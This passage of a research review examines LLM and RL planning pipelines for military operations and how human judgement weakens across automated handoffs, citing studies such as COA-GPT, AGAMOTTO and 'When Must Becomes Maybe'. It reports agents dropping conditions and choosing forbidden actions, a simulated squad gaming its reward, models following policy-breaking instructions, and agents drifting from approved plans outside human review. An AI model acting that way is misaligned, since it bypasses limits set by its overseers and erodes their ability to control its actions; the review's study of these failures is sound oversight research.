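The team also removed the stages one at a time, again with No_Brain as the opponent. Success was 73% without Planner and 77% without Analyst. Without Pathfinder it dropped to 65%, worse than the single model with no pipeline, so dividing the work into stages evidently isn't an advantage by itself.

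A plan's score depends heavily on the simulated enemy. In the easier scenario, plans by the model Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded in 4% of runs against the adaptive opponent and 6.67% against No_Brain, but in 66.67% when a third model, GLM-5, controlled the defence. A commander who saw only the GLM-5 result might approve plans that the other two opponents nearly always defeated.

Human experts appear only in a case study, where they ranked seven of IFPV's plans. Their order matched the simulator's except that they swapped the top two. Huang and colleagues conclude from the difference that expert judgement can't fully replace simulation. The result could equally suggest that experts who have time to read a plan can judge it rather well. A language model's ranking differed more from the simulator's, with fourth place going to a plan that the simulator ranked sixth after severe losses.

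### A planner and an executor

In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) built a two-stage chain to defend a simulated computer network. Having only two stages makes the handoff easier to examine. Every five time steps, a planner picks one subnet, or section of the network, to protect. At every step, an executor plants a decoy, cuts a machine off from the network, or does nothing. The planner passes the executor only its choice of subnet, without a reason, and that choice stays in force for five steps even if the executor's observations suggest that the attacker has moved elsewhere.

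Because the message always has the same form, the researchers could change the program on either side of it. One kind of controller used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It gained points for outcomes such as blocking the attacker, lost them for outcomes such as isolating a healthy machine, and had to be retrained for each network. The other kind was a ready-made large language model (LLM) with no training for the task. It received a text description of the situation and returned its decision as JSON.

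The study compared three arrangements. In RL+RL, both the planner and the executor were trained controllers. LLM+RL replaced only the planner with a language model, and LLM+LLM replaced both. A scripted attacker tried to spread from machine to machine until it could disrupt a server. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available general-purpose language model. The first number in each cell is the percentage of steps in which the attacker spread to another machine, and the second is the percentage in which it disrupted the server.

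| Arrangement | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL+RL | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
| LLM+RL | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
| LLM+LLM | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

Replacing only the planner helped somewhat on the two larger networks, but on the smallest it raised disruption from 1.22% to 16.45%. The trained executor may have adapted to the planner it trained with. When a capable language model also chose the actions, the attacker caused almost no disruption on any network. With the small Llama-3.2-3B as both planner and executor, however, the attacker disrupted the server in 14.10% of steps on the largest network, which was hardly better than RL+RL.

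The results suggest that a planner may matter little. On the largest network, three language models of very different sizes gave LLM+RL results that were identical to two decimal places. Either they all picked the same subnets, or the choice of subnet made hardly any difference with that executor.

If something similar held for the river pipeline, the commander would be reading a plan while the software executing it determined most of what happened. One cyber simulation is weak evidence for that. Doppalapudi and colleagues used a single random seed and didn't test RL+LLM, which would show how much the executor contributes by itself. They also describe no human step, so the study can't show what a person at the handoff would have noticed.

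Every decision by every language model was valid and usable, even when the model defended the network badly, so a check on format would have caught little.

The same structure can run much faster. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), a language model gives each of two game characters one of four trained skills (navigate, combat, secure or retreat) about every half second. The system first reduces exact values to labels, such as high, medium or low for a character's health. No person could approve commands at that speed, but people can still decide beforehand which skills exist and what instructions the model receives.

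### Systems that return the plan to a person

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) presents a US Army Research Laboratory system that puts a commander between planning and execution. The commander describes the mission, and the software, which used versions of GPT-4, offers courses of action within seconds, each with a name, a purpose and a drawing. The commander picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language. The software translates the plan into commands for a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II only after the commander approves it.

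In the 2024 test, friendly forces had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. To keep the comparison fair, the human feedback consisted of two fixed instructions. The first sent both aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second sent a scout to one bridge and split most of the other units into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. The software followed both instructions, but the experiment couldn't show whether a commander reading an unfamiliar plan would notice what needed correcting.

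The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert who controlled the units in real time with a mouse and keyboard. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because the plan gave each unit one command at the start, while the expert and the other programs could keep adjusting.

The approved plan also left some choices to the game. The plan could use only two commands. One orders a unit to attack a particular enemy unit, and the other sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight any hostile unit it meets on the way. A commander who approves the second command approves fights with enemies that nobody has individually selected, much like the strikes on future trucks at the river.

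By July 2026 the system had moved from the game to a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin in California. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) calls it an experimental testbed, with parts that researchers can swap without rebuilding the rest. The programme's manager regards communicating intent to machines across a dispersed team as a major unsolved problem, so leaders at several levels of command can now draw on a shared map to show what they want. The laboratory says the software could cut planning from hours or days to seconds, but gives no performance results from the exercise. It plans to study how such tools change the responsibilities of planning staffs.

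Corbett (2026), of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, contrasts AGAMOTTO, which is for much smaller units, with programmes such as Thunderforge that serve senior commanders and large staffs. A squad leader enters a mission in the Tactical Assault Kit, a map and planning tool already in wide use. Other software recreates the situation in a combat simulator and returns the result to the leader. The simulator can play out the leader's own plan, or it can run a second mode in which simulated soldiers learn by trial and error and the system is supposed to recommend a better plan. The simulator sends nothing to an execution system.

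Small units may have only a few hours to plan, so Corbett set a six-hour limit on an ordinary high-end computer. The first mode worked for a single squad following a set route. Early attempts in the second mode ran for more than eight hours. Later versions finished in roughly two and a half to four hours, but none produced a successful plan for the assigned mission, to attack and destroy an enemy squad.

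What the simulated squad learned instead shows how a stated aim can change when software turns it into a score. The designers gave large rewards for killing the enemy and tiny ones for moving closer to it. The variant with the highest reward averaged no enemy deaths and no friendly losses, so its points probably came almost entirely from moving closer. Corbett attributes the failure to training that settled too early on a mediocre solution, and proposes starting from the leader's own plan, an approach nobody has tested yet. A study of how much time and mental effort the tool adds or saves for its users has also yet to be done.

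The Korean architecture by Park and colleagues would automate more of the staff's work before a person decides. A language model extracts the assigned tasks from a superior's written order and infers any others that the mission requires. Other software develops options, war-games them against likely enemy plans and recommends one. The commander sees an explanation of each predicted outcome and keeps final authority. Park and colleagues leave testing the design in simulation to future work.

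The software would guess where unseen enemy units are, based on enemy doctrine and the terrain. The map would show observed units in solid lines and inferred ones in dashed lines, and the completed map would then feed the war game. A predicted 80% chance of success could therefore rest largely on guesses about where the enemy is. The commander would need to know that before relying on the prediction, so an explanation of it might have to include this detail.

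### What feedback can change

In the 2024 COA-GPT test, each unit followed its first command until the battle ended. This is open-loop operation, in which events during execution don't change the commands. In closed-loop operation, results return to the software and can change what it does next. Huang and colleagues call IFPV's workflow closed-loop because scores can return to the planning side, but each simulated attack runs open-loop.

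Knowing that a system is closed-loop doesn't tell a commander very much, because feedback can alter things of very different importance. The ferry at the river crossing provides an example of each:

- A route: a drone flies around a hill to get a better view of the landing.
- A task: the second drone takes over the patrol from the first.
- The plan: the landing becomes a target area.
- The reading of the intent: after the film of the crates, the software starts to count the ferry itself as military supplies.

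A commander would usually leave adjustments like the first two to subordinates. A change in how the intent is interpreted may be the hardest to detect, because the words on the screen stay the same.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adjusts a rescue mission in response to several kinds of feedback. In the main simulation, 40 robots deal with fires, leaks and casualties at a chemical plant. While one robot was fetching water, a drone found a nearer source, and the software redirected the robot, cutting the job from 40 seconds to 23. Another fire called for a metal mesh, but a drone searched for two minutes without finding one, so the software switched to water. The software also reconsidered which tasks to do, and in what order, when new fires or casualties appeared.

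The smaller changes were the most frequent. For one group of robots, the software reasoned about the overall tasks 10 times, broke tasks into steps 19 times and assigned those steps to robots 43 times. The mission rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying the order in which things must happen. The language model's steps must satisfy those rules, so it can't reorder the work freely.

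The system asks the operator for confirmation when certain events occur, and it is designed to keep these requests infrequent. Even so, the researchers counted 140 operator actions in an 11-minute mission, or about one every five seconds. Most involved identifying and checking what the robots' cameras had found.

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that directs a group of drones without human involvement once the mission has begun. A user states a goal, and a language model infers the objectives and limits from that sentence. The model then issues commands and receives the results until the goal is met or looks impossible. The system adds each new report from the drones to the same running text, and nothing clearly separates new facts about the world from a new interpretation of the mission. The software also has to decide when the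 mission is complete, which partly requires judging what the user wanted.

In simulated flights, the six tested models had trouble carrying out even simple missions reliably without extra support. Planning tools helped considerably, as did guardrails, which are automatic prompts that correct or redirect the model when, for instance, it leaves a task unfinished. Because the guardrails are part of the software, they make execution more dependable but don't give anyone a chance to reconsider the mission.

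Software can also write the feedback. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025) used language models to turn combat simulation data into reports with suggested improvements. Each report took one to five minutes. A commander might then read one model's account of how another model's plan performed, and would need the underlying data to check it.

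### What simulation results leave open

These experiments show that software can turn an aim into coordinated actions through several stages. They also allow fair comparisons between designs in the same simulator. IFPV's 61% comes from a two-dimensional battlefield with only military units, so it should not be taken as the chance that a real attack would succeed. Each run also lasts at most 20 seconds, which is too short for a person to finish reading the plan.

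Some simulators also give the software knowledge that a real headquarters wouldn't have. COA-GPT received the positions of all the enemy units, most of which waited in fixed defences. AGAMOTTO's soldiers can't take cover inside buildings, call for artillery or send someone ahead to look. The cyber-defence study more realistically gave its software only unreliable alerts, but its attacker followed a script. Chen and colleagues found similar results with a fleet of real robots. This makes it more plausible that such a chain can work outside a simulator, though nobody was trying to deceive or destroy the robots.

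A success rate also can't show whether an attack would be lawful, because it reflects only what the designers chose to score. In the COA-GPT test, a plan gained points for crossing bridges and destroying enemy units, and lost points for retreats and friendly losses. Harm to civilians had no effect on the score, so at the river, a plan that shelled the ferry landing could still score very well.

The simulations provide even less evidence about commanders. In IFPV and the cyber-defence study, nobody had to approve anything during a run, and the COA-GPT test used corrections set in advance. None of the three tested whether a person under pressure would understand a plan, spot its faults or stop it in time.

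The table compares the main systems.

| System | Stages | Automatic handoffs | Human steps | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFPV, by Huang and colleagues | Find routes, estimate results, write plan, check constraints, simulate, score | All of them, from intent to score | Commander states the intent and can use the scores | Two-dimensional air-combat simulator |
| Cyber defence, by Doppalapudi and colleagues | Choose subnet, choose action | Planner to executor, and executor to network | None described | Simulated networks of 15 to 1,010 machines |
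| COA-GPT, by Goecks and Waytowich | Write options, revise, translate into commands, simulate | Approved plan to game commands | Commander describes the mission, requests changes and approves | StarCraft II in 2024; Army exercise in July 2026, without published results |
| AGAMOTTO, by Corbett | Send mission data, simulate or search for a plan, return the result | Planning tool to simulator and back | Leader enters the mission and decides how to use the result | Simulated squad; no user study yet |
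| Korean architecture, by Park and colleagues | Analyse mission, develop options, war-game, recommend | Between the planning stages, as proposed | Commander makes the final decision | None yet |
| Rescue robots, by Chen and colleagues | Identify tasks, write steps, assign robots, act, replan | Assignment to robots, and many adjustments | Operator checks findings, chooses among options and guides the search | Simulated chemical plant and real robots |
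| Drone missions, by Iannoli and colleagues | Interpret goal, issue commands, monitor, adjust | All of them after the mission starts | User states the goal | Simulated drone flights |

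## How can human judgement weaken from one handoff to the next?

The simulated chains mostly ran without people at the intermediate steps. A real headquarters would put people at some of the handoffs, and each could do their job properly while the chain as a whole moved away from what the commander had decided. This can happen in at least six ways, each of which could change the outcome of the river plan without anyone disobeying an order.

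### Limits lost when intent becomes data

Suppose the commander approves the plan on the condition that nobody fires on the stretch of road near the clinic until the legal adviser has confirmed the clinic's exact position. The stage that interprets the commander's intent records this condition correctly. The planning stage shortens it to "clinic position to be confirmed", and the tasking stage tells the artillery battery only that there is a clinic nearby. The battery therefore receives no instruction to wait for the legal adviser's confirmation before firing on that stretch of road.

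Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured this kind of loss in invented office tasks. In one task, a company may not send a document to outsiders until a security review approves it. A reviewer model reads the full file and correctly reports that the approval is missing. Another model writes a handoff note, and an executor model chooses an action after seeing the note but not the full policy. In the paper's example, the note calls the approval a formality, and the executor asks to send the document. The table gives some results, all from cases where the reviewer had recognised the problem.

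| How the handoff treated the condition | Condition lost its force | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next stage to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Cited a similar past case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to test these distortions, and they told the executor that a caveat alone was no obstacle to acting. The percentages therefore show what can go wrong, but are weak evidence of how often it would in a military system. A follow-up test that compared repairs to the handoff is more directly useful. Without any repair, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of cases. Adding a statement of which approval was missing reduced this only to 73.4%, but adding a plain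 stop label reduced it to zero.

Rules also seem to survive handoffs less well than facts. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios that pair a sensitive fact with a rule about its use, such as an appointment that a scheduler may know about but must not mention in a report. They scored how well the facts and rules survived a handoff, with 1 meaning fully intact. When GPT-5-mini had only 25 words for the handoff, facts scored 0.997 and rules scored 0.690, down from 0.954 for rules under ordinary handoff conditions. In a chain of three handoffs where agents could recall only part of the earlier material, the score for rules fell by 0.38 between the first handoff and the third.

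How often GPT-5-mini revealed the protected fact depended heavily on how the rule was worded. It did so in 44 of 48 cases with no rule, 35 with a rule to "use discretion", and 2 with a direct order not to disclose. Similarly, a commander who tells the software to be careful near a village may add very little protection.

Over 48 hours, an agent may also have to summarise its own history to make room for new material, a process engineers call compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that agents keep information they can re-read from disk but lose some of the rules they can't re-read. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that an agent may then do things the user forbade or skip checks the user required.

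An automated chain can produce a finished plan even after it has misinterpreted the order. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) tested software that turns an operator's commands into spacecraft manoeuvres. A rule-based program recovered the intended mission 87% of the time with familiar phrasing but only 60% with new phrasing. With the new phrasing, the pipeline still completed 85% of its runs, so in at least a quarter of all runs it produced a finished plan that didn't match the order. A strong language model did much better and came close to the reference results on every set of commands.

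Small losses multiply along a chain. For illustration, suppose that each of the river pipeline's four handoffs preserves a given limit with probability 0.95, whatever happened at the others:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If each handoff has a 0.95 chance of preserving a limit, independently of the others, the limit survives all four handoffs about 81% of the time. If the order contains five such limits and they fail independently, all five survive only about 36% of the time. The 0.95 is invented, and the experiments above suggest that the true figure depends heavily on whether a handoff copies a limit or rewrites it.

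### Options removed before a person sees them

The planning stage may generate 40 courses of action for the river and show the commander the three that score highest. If it scores plans by how many trucks they destroy, blocking the road with felled trees could rank ninth and be left out. The commander then chooses freely among three plans that all involve killing drivers. A record of the meeting would show a person comparing options, asking sensible questions and making a decision.

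*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) relates this problem to two mental shortcuts that psychologists have studied. People tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist, which Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". People also anchor on a starting point, which pulls their final judgement towards it. A ranked list from a machine encourages both shortcuts, because the listed plans are easy to see while thinking of another takes effort, and the top entry serves as the anchor.

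The written analysis behind the options can have gaps too. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. The models read packets of ten to twelve documents about fictional crises and wrote briefs, which an AI grader checked against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The team compared the grader's verdicts with those of human planners. The best model met 62% of the requirements. The models did best on constraints and restraints, but still met only 72% of the requirements in that area.

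About six in ten of the failures were omissions, which are hard for a reader to notice because no sentence in the brief is wrong. In one brief, "willing regional partners" replaced the seven governments named in the documents. The models were weakest at identifying what the commander would still need to know before deciding, meeting only 31% of those requirements. In the river scenario, such a brief could describe both bridges accurately but omit the question of what to do if the enemy switched to the ferry.

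Models also presented some uncertain information as certain, so a commander relying on the brief couldn't weigh the doubt. In the brief's list of known facts, the models made 44% of the mistakes that the experts had specifically anticipated, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact.

### Later reviewers relying on earlier approval

An old map layer marks a depot as military, although a dairy has since taken it over, so the software labels lorries leaving it as military trucks. The commander approves the plan, the legal adviser sees that approval and adds another, and the officer with engagement authority sees both. Each of them may assume that someone earlier checked the depot. Even if all three check it themselves, they will probably use the same outdated map.

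Something similar happened before NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. US intelligence officers had the street address of a Yugoslav supply headquarters, but their map had no street numbers, so they estimated its position from the addresses of other buildings in the area, according to USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*. They identified the embassy by mistake. The CIA said that several stages of checking then failed, mainly because the databases of three defence organisations did not contain the embassy's correct location. In July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that no one at any stage had realised where the bombs were going.

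A second illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of plans are faulty, and that four reviews each catch half of the faults that remain. If the reviews are independent, the share of plans that stay faulty is

10% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625%

or one plan in 160. If all four reviewers see the same flawed evidence and catch the same faults, the last three find nothing new, and 5% of plans stay faulty, or one in 20. The file would show four approvals either way. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and adding a fifth signature does little good if they are close to the second one.

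Software can also misuse an approval that someone gave for a different purpose. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the handoff turned an exception that had expired and had a different scope into a precedent for going ahead. At the river, software could treat permission to hit a truck beside the clinic wall on the first night as evidence on the second that fire near the clinic is acceptable.

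### Approval that outlasts the facts behind it

Suppose a commander approves strikes on an approach road partly because a patrol reported that the villages along it were empty. Twelve hours later, families start coming home, some of them in old army trucks. The approval is valid for another 36 hours. The patrol report may be on file, but unless someone recorded that the approval depended on it, the software has no basis for linking the families' return to the permission to fire.

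In a human staff, the connection between a commander's approval and the reasons behind it often exists only in someone's memory. An intelligence officer who remembers why the commander was comfortable with the plan can call when that reason no longer holds. Automatic handoffs remove some of the people who would remember.

The system that the commander approved can also change. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent with lasting memory changes from one week to the next, even without a declared update, so evidence from earlier tests becomes less reliable. They inferred this from how such agents work and from 240 documented testing practices, without running experiments. Guertin, Schmidt and Robert (2026), in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*,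 also warn about deliberate updates, since a single one could cause failures to spread through tightly connected weapon networks. If an update changes the truck classifier during the operation, the commander's approval is still based on how the previous version performed.

### Small automatic changes that add up to a new plan

Few commanders would want to approve every small adjustment. Suppose the brigade lets the software move a drone's patrol area by up to 250 metres without asking. During the night the drone keeps detecting activity at the downstream edge of its area, and the software moves the area towards it eight times. By morning the drone is watching a place two kilometres from the one the commander approved, and the ferry landing is in view. Each move was within the rules because the software measured it from the previous position rather than the original one.

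Other settings can drift at the same time. The software might accept slightly less certain identifications in bad light, or shorten the wait before it passes a truck to the battery. A reviewer who looked at any single change would probably approve it, perhaps rightly, but nobody has reviewed the changes together.

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical planning system that behaves similarly. It keeps its planning history, so earlier options shape later ones, and it updates them without waiting for human direction. It also assigns supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to separate agents, then combines their answers. Because each output becomes the next input, variation accumulates along the chain, and the same starting information can lead to substantially different plans. A commander who saw the system produce a cautious plan in rehearsal can't assume it will produce the same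 plan again.

Human plans drift too, but a staff that makes eight small changes overnight is likely to include someone who was present for both the first and the last.

### Too little time to review

A brigade could respond by sending every change to a person. Suppose the software makes 120 changes an hour and the brigade divides them between two reviewers. Each reviewer has 60 seconds per change, with no time for breaks, telephone calls or a change that takes ten minutes to understand. If both reviewers must look at every change, they have only 30 seconds for each. Changes will also tend to come in bursts when something unexpected happens, which is when they most need attention.

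Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini distinguish two reasons why time runs short. Scarcity is inherent when the situation itself imposes the deadline, as in early warning of a nuclear attack, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between a missile's launch and its impact. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to check the alarm, which could take up all the time gained, or more. Leaders can't infer from a system's high average accuracy whether a particular alarm is the rare false one. The system may also make errors that no human observer would make, and because it is opaque, it takes time to establish why it raised the alarm.

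Scarcity is induced when an organisation creates the deadline by expecting people to keep up with the machine. The main example is Israeli target selection in Gaza, where an anonymous source told journalists that superiors judged reviewers by how many targets they produced. Blame can add to the pressure, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides the software will answer for it personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software.

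The river example has both inherent and induced deadlines. If a truck is two minutes from the bridge, the brigade can't extend that time. But the brigade is mostly responsible for the 120 changes an hour, since it decided how often the software replans and how many people review the results. It could slow the software down or assign more reviewers. The distinction is harder to draw when the enemy also speeds up, because a pause that did no harm yesterday may now let trucks across. A commander can then describe almost any induced deadline as inherent, so it is worth asking what would be lost by waiting.

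### The mechanisms in "Losing the Loop"

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay for the US National Defense University, describes how such pressures build on one another as a system becomes more autonomous. In part one, dated 21 April, the change begins when the system ranks and filters information before a person sees it. The operator keeps formal authority but becomes more of a supervisor, who has less time to think and sees the situation as the system has already framed it. As autonomy increases further, people have most of their influence earlier, when they design the system or authorise its use. Authority is then spread across designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes harder to say who was responsible for an action.

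The essay adds two mechanisms that may not be visible in a single operation. One is habit. When a system performs quickly and consistently, its users question it less, and in time they may give its reasoning at least as much weight as their own analysis. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Feedback can also weaken human judgement. The data systems that informed a strike may report its effects too, so commanders infer the outcome instead of observing it. At the river, the software labels a milk lorry as a military truck and the battery destroys it. The feedback stage then counts another military truck destroyed and raises its estimate of the plan's success, and the error stands unless someone inspects the wreck. Annett and Giordano recommend continuous checks against conditions on the ground, but they acknowledge that such checks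 take up some of the time the software was supposed to save, which tempts commanders to skip them.

In part two, Annett and Giordano observe that friction used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI removes much of it. They think risk grows mainly when human engagement weakens, not simply when autonomy increases. Their account is plausible but remains a set of hypotheses. In part one they call the cognitive effects measurable without giving any measurements, and in part two they say that early intelligence systems have already narrowed people's options without naming any of those systems.

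### Davidovic's argument that agents displace judgement

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that designers of some systems can't fix these problems separately, because the features that cause them are also the reason for using the systems. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, is concerned with agents built on large language models that manage battles or combine reports from many sources into a single picture (data fusion). She identifies four such features, which the table applies to the river.

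| Feature | What an agent could do at the river | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send a drone for another look at a doubtful truck without asking an officer | The choice of when a person gets involved |
| Interpretation | Work out from video, radio traffic and patrol reports what counts as military supplies | Judgement about what the evidence and the rules mean |
| Goal-directedness | Break "stop the supplies" into smaller goals and reorder them as events unfold | Authority over what the intent amounts to in practice |
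| Dynamic memory | Accept a less certain match because tree shade changed a truck's colour last time | A shared background against which to judge the decision |

Instructing the language model to consult a person in certain cases may not solve this, because the model also interprets the instruction. For example, if it must ask when an identification is doubtful, it decides which identifications are doubtful.

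People disagree about how much human judgement an attack needs and where, but Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, it should be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. Data fusion largely explains why one target was struck and another wasn't, so if an agent does the fusing, human judgement is missing from that part of the explanation. She concludes that militaries can't justifiably use such agents for these tasks in lethal settings under current and foreseeable conditions. She says it is unclear how far such uses have gone in practice.

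One of three objections she considers is that people exercise judgement when they develop and test the agent. She accepts that humans needn't decide at every step, but thinks that if an agent keeps rewriting its own goals, the developers' and commander's intentions are too far removed from the outcome to explain it. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She replies that they couldn't follow so much processing without help from other AI agents, and leaves open whether it would be enough for people to supervise those agents.

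Davidovic answers the objection that a person still makes the final decision to attack by comparing that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. We would explain that mistake by what the officer left out, not by who signed the charge.

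This is her most convincing reply, and it applies to any system that removes options or evidence before a person decides. But commanders have always depended on analysts who choose what to show them, as the prosecutor depends on the police. When an agent makes the selection instead, there is no human analyst to ask why the video was missing. Her argument is therefore strongest as a warning about losing the analyst. It is less clear that the commander's own judgement becomes ineffectual, because that depends on what needs explaining. The commander chose the road and can explain why the battery fired there, but there may be no human explanation for why it fired at a particular lorry.

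### Can people set firm limits in advance?

If the commander's choices explain the boundaries of an operation, one could try to rely more on those boundaries for human control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes moving people from controlling execution to mission command, in which a commander gives high-level direction and leaves execution to the lowest level possible. Its main reason is that direct human control slows decisions and so loses the speed advantage that the machines were meant to provide.

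Mission command relies on subordinates who understand what the commander wants and can adapt to surprises. An agent in that role would have to interpret intent, which is what Davidovic objects to. A firm limit, such as a geofence around the road, needs no interpretation, so ordinary code can enforce it. Code can also use a clock and a counter to stop the battery from firing after the 48th hour or more than ten times without new approval. Davidovic recommends building in controls that no language model interprets. Such controls would let the commander's judgement shape the result however inventive the agent became.

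A geofence, though, can't show whether a vehicle inside it is military, and it can become outdated like any other approval. When families return to the villages, it will still permit fire on the road they are using. Davidovic's argument therefore seems right about the choice of individual trucks but too strong about the operation as a whole.

### Could software carry limits more faithfully than people?

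The comparison so far has somewhat overstated how well human staffs perform. A pipeline that did as well as a real staff might still look bad when compared with an imaginary perfect one. Tired officers misread maps, shorten orders and forget to pass on conditions. Even a well-understood purpose can change between two levels of command. When researchers asked company commanders in four US Army battalions how they would respond to situation reports, the battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases.

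Structured software has an advantage here because it can copy a field any number of times without changing it. In the office experiments by Sun and colleagues, direct copying preserved every condition and led to no forbidden actions. Wang and colleagues gave each sensitive fact a machine-readable list of the people allowed to see it. Leaks fell to 0 in 48 cases on both of their main models and to 4 in 48 on another, which had leaked in 36 without any rule. A program can also check every task against the no-strike list equally reliably at any hour.

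But the researchers had worked out the correct lists themselves. When they reversed the entries, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 cases, about as often as with no rule at all. With 30% of the entries wrong, the two main models leaked in 11 and 15 cases. Software that copies limits accurately will also copy bad ones, just as an error-free pipeline would still have passed on the wrong location in Belgrade. A great deal therefore depends on the first conversion from words to fields.

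Performance also varies between models. In *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), some models did what the user asked even when it broke operational policy, while others changed or rejected unsafe instructions. Gemma-2B, a small model, succeeded in every mission. The test used only ten commands, so this result shows that a model can follow the rules but gives little evidence of how reliably it would do so.

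The case for software is therefore strong for limits that fit into a data field, such as an area, a deadline or a missing approval. It is much weaker for a limit like "spare civilian traffic", where a person may have to notice that the wording doesn't cover villagers on a ferry.

A fair test would give the same orders to trained staffs, automated pipelines and mixtures of the two, under the same time pressure. The orders should include some limits that are easy to write as data and others that depend on the purpose of the operation. The organisers would plant a few false facts and change the situation halfway through. They would also need to check each limit at every handoff, because the result can be good even when the record of the limits is damaged. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, light summaries weakened a quarter of the conditions without causing any forbidden actions. The organisers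 should record which faults each reviewer catches, to find out how much four reviews catch beyond what one would.

*MA-Bench* could have supplied a small part of this comparison, but it has no briefs written by people. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a planning team needs a week or more to write one.

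## How well do people check plans that a machine has made?

A review point protects the villagers at the ferry only if the officer who reads the new plan notices what is wrong with it. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking for decades, but most of their studies tested one recommendation at a time, and few used military participants.

### Findings from the cockpit

Much of the early work concerned aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with ordinary instruments only and some with an automated monitoring aid as well. Students with the aid missed more of the problems it failed to report than students without it did, which psychologists call errors of omission. Many also made errors of commission, following the aid's wrong instructions even though their instruments were working and contradicted it.

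Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 scale ranks machines by how much they leave to the operator, in ten levels from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the person. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance, but people coped worse when it failed. This was especially true when the machine went beyond presenting information to choosing the action, as software that writes courses of action does.

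Good software can also make people worse at checking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from software. An officer at the river would make this mistake by ignoring the software's correct warning that a lorry is carrying milk.

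### Advice on aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this question with a military task. They tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

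Participants gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could change their answer. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied these conditions and whether the recommendation was correct.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The estimate for people with the most background is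 less certain than those for the middle of the range because few people scored that high, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The paper's appendix is more useful for plan review because it separates switches that corrected an error from switches that introduced one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, corrections made up about half of these switches at low levels of AI background and nearly 70% at high levels. So people with more background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just taking less of it.

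The participants were also poor at the task. In the practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing between the two possible answers would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing has a decent reason to accept advice from a well-tested system, so some of the switching may have been sensible.

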